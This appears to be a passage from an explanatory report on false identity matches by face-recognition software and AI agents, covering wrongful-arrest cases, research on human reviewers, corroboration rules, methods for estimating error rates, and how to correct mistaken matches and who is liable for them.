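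Kilmer allegedly told the court in his complaint that he had used "investigatory tools", without mentioning face recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 (another account says 2024) and held him for about two weeks. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 7 May, after Osorio proved that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man entered the bank. A call to his employer might have established this before anyone applied for a warrant.

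In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to a Reuters report relayed in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw "good reason" to think nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. At this stage, Kilmer does not have qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established rights.

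Meredith ruled on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would make a valid claim. Meredith therefore did not find that Kilmer had relied on the match alone. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the evidence may show that he did more than Osorio alleges. Other courts can disagree with the ruling because it comes from a single trial court.

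In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another false match and held her for ten hours. The judge in her lawsuit called the arrest troubling but dismissed the case in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause (Insurance Journal, 2025). Unlike in Osorio's case, the victim had also picked Woodruff's photograph from a lineup. Whether that identification corroborated the match depends on how her photograph came to be in the lineup.

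### Why another look at the face adds little

Face-recognition software searches a gallery of photos for the people who look most like the person in the picture. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, the top candidate is an innocent person chosen for his resemblance to the culprit. An officer who then compares the two faces is repeating the test that selected this person, and a lookalike is much more likely to pass it than an ordinary stranger.

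A rough calculation shows how little certainty the officer's approval may add. James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, said that the software used by itself would misidentify people 96 percent of the time, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in the case of Robert Williams, another man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested. Craig's figure was a remark, not a measurement, but if it is right, 40 of every 1,000 top candidates are the culprit. If an officer accepts 90 percent of the right candidates and 40 percent of the lookalikes, the officer approves 36 right people and 384 wrong ones, and the match probability rises only from 4 to 8.6 percent.

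Evidence of another kind can raise the probability of a match far more. Suppose that phone records place 70 percent of culprits at the scene, but only one in 10,000 innocent lookalikes from distant states. Of the same 1,000 candidates, the records would fit 28 culprits and, on average, 0.1 innocent people, so the match probability would be 99.7 percent. The same records are weaker evidence against candidates who live near the bank. If one in 50 innocent candidates would have been there anyway, the probability is 59 percent.

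Evidence is independent of a face match if an innocent person who looks like the culprit is no more likely to fit it than one who doesn't. A fingerprint from the counter is independent in this sense, and so is a receipt from another state. A lineup is not, because the witness compares each face with a memory of the culprit, and the software has already supplied the face that most resembles him. In a brief supporting Woodruff, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a face recognition search is "inherently suggestive".

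Some evidence unrelated to the face is also weaker than it appears. When the gallery consists of booking photographs, nearly every candidate has an arrest record, so an arrest record is almost no evidence that a particular candidate is the culprit.

Robert Dillon's case in Florida shows how a lineup can be weaker still. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl to leave with him. Face-recognition software returned Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away, as a match. Police then had a lineup prepared. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) reports how Dillon's lawyers describe that lineup in a proposed new complaint. The girl believed the man was in his sixties, but the other five men in the lineup were about 44 to 54. Police allegedly showed the lineup only to the restaurant's manager, who had not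 witnessed the encounter. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October 2024. The city opposes the new complaint, and the court has not decided whether to accept it.

In January 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton and held him for nearly ten hours. Software had falsely matched him to the suspect in a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police said that officers had made their own visual comparison after the software proposed him. This human review checked only resemblance, on which a lookalike was bound to do well.

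### Experiments on people who review matches

White, Dunn and colleagues tested users of passport-fraud software in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Each participant saw a photograph and eight similar faces that the software had picked from a large passport database, and had to decide whether any showed the same person. Participants were wrong more than half the time with adults and more than 60 percent of the time with children. These figures include overlooking the right face as well as choosing a wrong one, so they are not false-match rates.

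Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners scored 20 percentage points higher but still made many mistakes. Practice alone may not help because an officer who approves a wrong face rarely finds out.

Being told the software's answer also influences reviewers. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some were told that a computer or another person had already judged each pair to be the same person or different people, and others were told of no earlier decision. The earlier decision moved ratings by a full step on the scale, whether it was attributed to a computer or a person.

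Seeing the earlier decision didn't affect how well the volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones, but it did change how much similarity they required before accepting a match. Hiding the software's answer from a reviewer therefore needn't make them less accurate, and it removes the bias towards agreeing with it.

In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2023) tested whether people could correct the mistakes of an accurate system. Across five experiments, participants judged whether pairs of faces matched after seeing the decision of simulated software that was right more than 90 percent of the time. The software improved their accuracy, but they never did as well as the software alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often accepted its mistakes, including mistakes on pairs that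 people find easy.

Human judgment can still improve accuracy if the person reaches it without seeing the algorithm's answer. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues gave 20 difficult pairs of faces to several groups of people and to four algorithms. Combining one trained examiner's rating with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The examiner and the algorithm had worked independently and tended to make different mistakes.

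These experiments measure only the visual comparison of faces, whereas an officer in a police investigation can also look for other evidence. The results give little reason to trust visual comparison as the last check before an arrest.

### Rules that require other evidence

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and accepted stricter rules. Its police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a face-recognition candidate to the crime before putting that person in a lineup. The city also agreed to train officers and to review every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

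The rule on lineups is the most important part, because it stops police from counting one piece of evidence twice. Under a rule that only forbids arrests based on "a match alone", police could arrest a lookalike as soon as a witness picked that person out of a lineup.

Maryland adopted a similar principle by statute. Since October 2024, its police can use a match to help establish probable cause only if they also have evidence that they obtained independently. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause.

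A rule that officers must treat matches only as leads is of little use if nobody can tell whether they followed it. Florence's police department reportedly already had such a rule when Kilmer applied for his warrant. If his application referred only to "investigatory tools", the judge had no reason to ask for corroboration. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) proposes regulating face recognition through special warrants. If police needed one before running a search, a judge would at least know that software was involved, but not whether the candidate it later returned was the right person.

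Fargo now bans the use of other departments' face-recognition results. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), officers may search for an unknown suspect only after other attempts at identification have failed. This will reduce the number of searches, but it will also limit them to cases where the police have the least other evidence. The policy protects people like Lipps only if detectives gather new evidence once they have a name, for example by finding out where the person was on the day of the crime.

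### The case for using matches as leads

Police argue that an uncertain match can still be useful, because a camera may provide the only clue to a crime and a name gives detectives somewhere to start. If only 4 percent of top candidates are right, officers must investigate 25 on average to find one culprit. At two hours each, that is 50 hours of work, which is reasonable for a murder but probably not for a stolen bicycle. Most innocent candidates will come to little harm if detectives check records discreetly and rule them out.

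The benefits of police facial recognition are harder to measure than the arrests. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson et al., 2024) compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020. Adopting the technology was associated with lower rates of homicide and other violent crime, with no sign of greater racial disparities in arrests for violence. But cities chose when to adopt it and may have improved their policing in other ways at the same time.

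London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live face recognition in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts among more than three million faces scanned. None of the ten led to an arrest. An officer who stops someone can ask for a name and look at documents within minutes, so the review doesn't depend on the face alone. The figures don't show how many of those arrested the police would have caught anyway.

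Cleveland detectives used a facial recognition match to identify Qeyeon Tolbert as a suspect in a killing, then searched an apartment and found a gun that they say was the murder weapon (Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*). The trial judge excluded the evidence because the warrant application had not disclosed the face search. An appeals court later ruled that the omission did not violate Tolbert's rights (*Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*). Defence lawyers objected in a further brief that the detective had presented a lead as a positive identification (Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues, in *State v. Tolbert*). The lead was valuable if the gun is the murder weapon, but one good result doesn't show that the method is reliable, since the same procedure could have sent officers to a stranger's home.

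The argument for treating a proposed match as a lead is strongest when the next step is a discreet check that can rule the person out. It doesn't justify an arrest at the same level of confidence. British police forces that pressed for a lower match threshold were relying on their officers to do that checking.

### What the reviewer needs

Suppose an insurer's AI agent finds a news report about a convicted fraudster and concludes that he is a customer, because his name, town and occupation match the customer's. It asks an employee for permission to cancel the customer's policy. If the employee just rereads the article and confirms that those three details match, the review adds nothing, since the agent chose the article because they matched.

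The employee should look for a detail that the agent did not use to find the candidate. For instance, if the customer visited the insurer's office on a day when the fraudster was in prison, they are different people. If the only remaining evidence is a photograph, the employee should reject the match rather than judge the likeness by eye.

The reviewer should also reach a provisional judgment before seeing the agent's score or conclusion. The insurer could show the customer's file beside the article, ask which details conflict, and only then reveal the agent's reasoning. Showing a score first does more harm if people mistake it for the probability that the match is correct. In Dillon's case, a patrol officer allegedly emailed the result as a match, with "Similarity: 93%" and no warning that it was only a lead. If a second person has to confirm the match, as the EU will require for some biometric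 systems, that person shouldn't see the first reviewer's answer either.

An employee who has to review 200 proposed matches in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which is enough to compare two documents but not to telephone an employer and wait for an answer. An organisation that expects a decision within minutes in practice limits the review to what the agent put on the screen. Checking evidence outside the file takes longer, so the agent should leave the policy in force while the employee waits.

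A reviewer must also have the power to reject a match. *ICE's Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All In Danger* (Laperruque, 2025) describes how US immigration officers began using face recognition in the field in 2025, after previously using it only in investigations. According to court testimony, their app, Mobile Fortify, returned two different wrong names when an officer scanned the same detained woman twice. The conflicting results should have cast doubt on both names. Yet Representative Bennie Thompson said that immigration officials had told Congress they treat a match as definitive and that officers may disregard a birth certificate. If that is the practice, an officer who has better evidence than the app's match has no power to act on it.

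Finally, the reviewer needs a record that includes evidence against the match. Three days after the match with Dillon, a crime analyst reported that he had run the picture through several other face-recognition programs "with negative results". The proposed complaint says that nobody compared the two findings or told the Jacksonville Beach police. A search of licence-plate readers also found no trace of Dillon's truck or motorcycle near the scene. The detective allegedly left this out of his warrant application, along with Dillon's description of a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that no reasonable judge who saw all the facts would have approved the arrest.

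Finding no trace of the truck was modest evidence that Dillon was elsewhere, not proof. If the readers would have recorded a visiting truck 60 percent of the time, its absence from their records would reduce the odds that he was there by 60 percent. This evidence also did not depend on his face. An agent should attach the results of every search it ran to the proposed match, including searches that found nothing or found somebody else, so the reviewer can weigh them before deciding.

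## Measuring the error rate and correcting mistakes

An organisation needs to know how often its agent and reviewers together act toward the wrong person. If a clinic tests them on 3,000 independent cases with known answers and finds no mistakes, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence that their error rate is below about 0.1 percent, but not that it is zero.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent cases without a mistake is

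(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 cases, p is 0.1 percent. If the true rate were any higher, the clinic would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

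If one mistake turns up, the clinic needs about 4,700 cases to support the same limit, and if two turn up, it needs about 6,300. It can't discard a failed test and start again. An agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 cases has a 5 percent chance of passing each 3,000-case test, so it will eventually pass if the clinic keeps repeating the test.

Measuring an error rate takes more cases than showing that it is low. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a British guide from 2002, gives a "Rule of 30", under which a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90 percent confident that the true rate is within 30 percent of the observed one. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, finding 30 errors takes about 30,000 cases.

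Both rules assume independent cases. According to the guide, ten samples from each of 100 people provide less certainty than one sample from each of 1,000. If an agent that confuses someone with a namesake does so in every search for that person, ten searches for each of 300 people count as only 300 independent cases. Finding no errors then supports an upper limit of 1 percent on the error rate instead of 0.1 percent.

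Some certification rules account for chance in test results. *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies sign-in technology, requires the upper end of an 80 percent confidence interval for the error rate, not just the observed rate, to fall below the limit. For the stricter level of face-based identity checks, the limit on false matches is 1 in 3,000, and the test needs only 100 people. They form 4,950 pairs, but each person appears in 99 of them, so one person with many lookalikes could noticeably change the result.

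### Building the test set

A test set that contains only findable people with distinctive names will make almost any agent look safe. It should also include the situations in which agents pick the wrong person.

| Test case | Mistake it can reveal | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| A known person with distinctive details | Missing an easy match, or switching to another identifier during the task | Act on that person |
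| Two people with the same name and birth date | Choosing whichever record comes first | Find or ask for a detail that separates them |
| Twins, or a parent and child, at one address | Counting shared family details as separate evidence | Use the first name or birth date, or ask |
| A person whose old phone number now belongs to someone else | Trusting an outdated record | Confirm through another channel |
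| A person who is not in the pool | Returning the closest namesake | Report that there is no reliable match |

The clinic can test the agent on staff who consent, or on invented patients added to a copy of its database. It should hide some test cases from the developers, who might otherwise tune the agent to the test.

The order in which a tool lists records also affects the measured error rate. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) took tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, and added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the second customer first, earlier AI agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. If the right record always came first, an agent that always took the top result would get a perfect score. Test cases should therefore put the wrong record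 first about half the time.

The same researchers compared two ways for a search tool to report a second match. When the tool showed one record and gave the count as two, most of the earlier agents acted on that record, but when it listed both records, most of them stopped. The clinic should therefore test the agent with the search tool it will use, and may be able to prevent some mistakes by changing the tool.

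A deliberately difficult test overstates the error rate in ordinary use. Suppose the agent picks the wrong person in 4 percent of cases where the patient has a namesake and 0.05 percent of other cases. If half the test cases involve namesakes, the overall error rate is about 2 percent. If only 3 percent of real requests involve them, the rate in ordinary use is about 0.17 percent. The clinic can adjust its test results this way only if it knows how common each kind of case is among its own patients.

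People whose identities are known can be unusually easy to identify, like the Hacker News users whom Lermen and colleagues tested. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) had to correct its accuracy figures because the correct answers were known for only 15 percent of records in an HIV cohort, and those records did not represent the rest.

### Results by action and by group

The average error rate can be low even when the most harmful actions go wrong far too often. The counts in the table are invented, and the harm figures come from the earlier examples.

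| Action | Times taken | Wrong person | Error rate | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a neutral message | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 45 |
| Disclosing a record | 900 | 9 | 1.0% | 9,000 |
| Freezing an account | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 1,000 |
| All actions | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 10,045 |

Disclosures are 9 percent of the actions but do about 90 percent of the harm. Suppose also that six of the nine wrong disclosures occurred among 100 patients with very common names. Although the agent was right in 99 percent of all disclosures, it was right only 94 percent of the time for those patients, below the 95.2 percent that the clinic requires when it can't check.

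With only six errors, the true error rate for that group could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 percent, so the clinic should run more tests on people with common names and require a check in the meantime. Testing 3,000 cases for each combination of five action types and six groups would take 90,000 cases, which is more than the clinic can run, so it should spend most of its testing on the most harmful actions.

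The clinic should also check the accuracy of matches that barely pass the threshold separately. If 900 matches are right 99.9 percent of the time and 100 that barely pass are right 90 percent of the time, the average is 98.9 percent. This meets the clinic's requirement, but the agent should not have acted on the 100 matches that barely passed.

### Estimating false matches without known answers

Once an agent is in use, nobody has a list of correct identifications to check it against. Statistical agencies have the same problem when they link files about millions of people, and they have developed several ways to estimate how many links are wrong.

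In a clerical sample, staff examine randomly chosen accepted matches and decide which are wrong. They can examine a larger share of the doubtful matches if they weight the results afterwards. For example, suppose the agent accepted 9,000 strong matches and 1,000 weak ones, and staff check 200 of each. If they find ten errors among the weak matches, about 50 of the 1,000 are probably wrong. If they find none among the strong ones, up to 1.5 percent, or 135 matches, could still be wrong.

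Reviewers also make mistakes. Doidge and colleagues point out that the quality of the available data limits what clerical review can achieve. The review of the sample should therefore include evidence that the agent did not use, such as a phone call to the patient.

**Model-based estimates.** If match probabilities are accurate, adding up each accepted match's probability of being wrong gives the expected number of false matches. A thousand matches that are each 99 percent likely to be correct should include about ten false ones. *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model* (Block, 2018), a Statistics Canada conference paper, proposed this method for Canada's register of voters. It calculates the probabilities from how often birth dates agree. In a sample of 49,000 records, 98.77 percent of the register's birth dates were fully accurate, while two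 different people share a typical birth date about 0.01 percent of the time.

Suppose 100,000 pairs of records agree on name and sex, and 200 of them also agree on birth date. About ten of those 200 would agree by chance, so about 190 are true matches. Each of the 200 pairs therefore has a 95 percent probability of being a true match, and this estimate can be made without examining any of them.

The weak point is Block's assumption that different people share a birth date purely by chance. People with the same name tend to be close in age, as Goel and colleagues found among American voters. If this doubled the rate of coincidences, 20 of the 200 pairs would be false, rather than the estimated 10. Block had not yet compared his estimates with those from other methods.

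Winglee, Valliant and Scheuren (2005), in *A Case Study in Record Linkage*, tested SimRate, a method for estimating linkage error rates, on a US survey that matched patients' reports of medical visits to their providers' records. SimRate generates artificial pairs that agree and disagree about as often as real ones, gives each pair a match weight, and counts how many fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. The test used 10,000 simulated matching pairs and 10,000 non-matching ones.

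For 1996, SimRate estimated that the software would accept 9.0 percent of non-matching pairs and miss 5.2 percent of matching ones. Reference samples of real pairs gave rates of 5.5 and 3.3 percent. One likely reason for the gap is that SimRate's model of matching pairs was based on links the software had already made, some of which were wrong.

The researchers also tried a mixture model, which treats the match weights as a blend of two bell-shaped groups, one for true matches and one for false ones. It estimated that 9.1 percent of links were false, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.0 to 12.2. The people who had matched the records by hand put the figure at 14.5 percent. The real weights did not form bell-shaped groups. The model also produced no usable estimate for the 1998 data when the researchers reused settings from 1996 and 1997.

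SimRate and the mixture model measure different things, although people call both results a false-match rate. SimRate gives the share of non-matching pairs that the software accepts. The mixture model gives the share of accepted links that are wrong, which is the figure an operator needs to check whether links meet a required confidence. As in searches of large pools, accepting even a tiny share of the non-matching pairs can make half of all links wrong.

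**Synthetic records.** A method published in 2025 estimates that share by adding invented people to one of the files, since any link to an invented person must be false. If 1,000 invented records are added to 10,000 real ones and the software links five of the invented records, it has probably also made about 50 false links to real records. If it made 1,000 links to real records in total, about 5 percent of them would be false.

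In *FlexRL*, Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026) compared this method with adding up match probabilities. They ran several linkage programs on simulated files whose true matches they knew.

| Linkage program | Links that were actually wrong | Estimate from match probabilities | Estimate from synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRL | 13% | 19% | 18% |
| fastLink | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| FlexRL, allowing for changed details | 18% | 20% | 37% |
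| fedmatch | 51% | 10% | 8% |

The two estimates for fedmatch were close to each other but both badly wrong, so agreement between methods doesn't prove that either is right. When the methods disagree, Robach and colleagues advise relying on the one with the more plausible assumptions. Adding up probabilities works only if the linkage model is right. Synthetic records work only if the invented people are as easy to confuse with real people as real people are with each other, so the records must include realistic families and common names.

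When an agent searches the web rather than a fixed file, an operator can't add invented people to the data but can ask the agent to find people who don't exist, without letting it contact anyone. Every name it returns is a false match, so the test measures the error rate for people who aren't on the web, but not for people who are and have namesakes. None of these methods can replace having people check a modest random sample against outside evidence.

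### Why complaints miss most errors

If an agent mistakes someone for a fraudster, that person may see only a refusal, or nothing at all. Someone who receives a stranger's test result may delete it without telling anyone.

A random audit can show how many mistakes go unreported. Suppose the clinic's agent took 50,000 actions last year and patients complained about 12 mistakes. Staff then check a random sample of 1,000 actions and find four mistakes, which suggests about 200 in all. Complaints would have revealed only 6 percent of them. With so few errors in the sample, the true total could be from about 55 to 510, but even the lowest figure is more than four times the number of complaints.

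Missed matches are even harder to count, because an audit of completed actions never includes them. When an agent reports that a patient has no record, the case usually ends there. The clinic should also audit a sample of these reports and regularly search for people it knows are in the database.

Two different search methods can also be used to estimate how many patients both missed. If one finds 90 patients, the other finds 80, and 72 appear in both, the estimated total is 90 × 80/72, or 100. The two methods together found 98, so about two are missing. This assumes that the methods fail independently. If a changed surname causes both methods to miss the same patients, more than two are missing.

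### Correcting a mistake

Suppose the clinic's agent has emailed a scan result for the Maria Garcia in Pasadena to the Maria Garcia in Baytown, and filed a copy in the Baytown woman's record. The clinic should first pause action on both records, since a doctor might treat the wrong woman.

It then has to tell the patient in Pasadena what the clinic disclosed and when, so that she can judge the risk to herself, and tell the patient in Baytown that the result isn't hers. Neither message should identify the other woman, because that would disclose more than the original mistake did.

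Undoing the action means reversing each of its effects. The clinic can remove the result from the Baytown record, cancel any appointment made because of it and ask the recipient to delete the email. It should keep a restricted log of the mistake, because either woman might need the evidence for a complaint.

The correction must reach everyone who received the false claim, including insurers, other clinics and any AI agent that has saved it. It should specify the error, which is that the scan result is accurate but belongs to another patient. Similarly, Google had to stop attaching another man's news articles to Ashley MacIsaac, but nobody had to delete the articles.

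Next, the clinic should record that patients 20417 and 20471 are different people, with the evidence and the date. Otherwise, software that looks for duplicates may merge their records, or the agent may confuse the two patients again. This entry has to be in the database, where every program can check it, not just in one agent's notes. Staff must also be able to reverse it, since a decision to separate two records can be wrong.

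Finally, the clinic should recheck other cases the same fault could have affected. These include other actions involving either woman, other patients who share a name and birth date, and other matches that relied on the same outdated source. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) describes how one weak link can join hundreds of unrelated records. If software links record A to record B and record B to record C, it treats A and C as belonging to the same person without comparing them. Removing the link between A and B may leave other false links in place, so the clinic has to compare the records in the group again.

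Block considers false matches more serious than missed ones, partly because they are harder to correct. A false match puts false information into the register, whereas officials can often make a missed match later, when a change of address gives them enough evidence.

### Rights to correction and who pays

The EU's GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay, and an organisation normally has a month to respond to a request. While the organisation checks a disputed record, the person can require it to restrict its use of that record. It must also send the correction to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If a misdirected record puts someone at high risk, the organisation must tell that person without waiting for a complaint.

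The United States has no general federal right to correct personal data, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people strong rights over credit and background reports. The reporting company must normally investigate a dispute within 30 days and delete or correct anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify. The consumer can then have the company notify recent recipients of the report. A lender, landlord or employer that refuses someone because of a report must tell them and name the company that supplied it, so a wrongly matched person has a chance to discover the mistake.

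Other American rights to correct a record depend on who holds it. Patients can ask a healthcare provider to amend their medical records, and Californians can ask larger businesses to correct personal information. Many agents that look people up for a private user fall outside all of these laws.

Liability is clearest where a statute assigns it. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must compensate people for damage from a violation, including distress, unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way. Its software supplier is also liable if the supplier broke its own duties under the law or ignored the organisation's lawful instructions. A clinic would therefore struggle to avoid liability by blaming its agent. The person must still show actual damage, not just a violation.

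Under the American credit-reporting law, a company that negligently breaks the rules owes compensation for the harm it causes. If the violation was wilful, it may owe each person $100 to $1,000 without proof of the amount of harm, plus punitive damages. But since the Supreme Court's decision in Ramirez's case, people can claim these sums in federal court only if they have suffered a concrete harm.

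Outside such statutes, courts have settled little about how to divide liability between the developer of an AI agent and the organisation that uses it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it mainly concerns injury, damaged property and lost data, and an invasion of privacy alone is not grounds for a claim. MacIsaac's suit against Google might have tested a similar argument about defective design, but it ended without a ruling.
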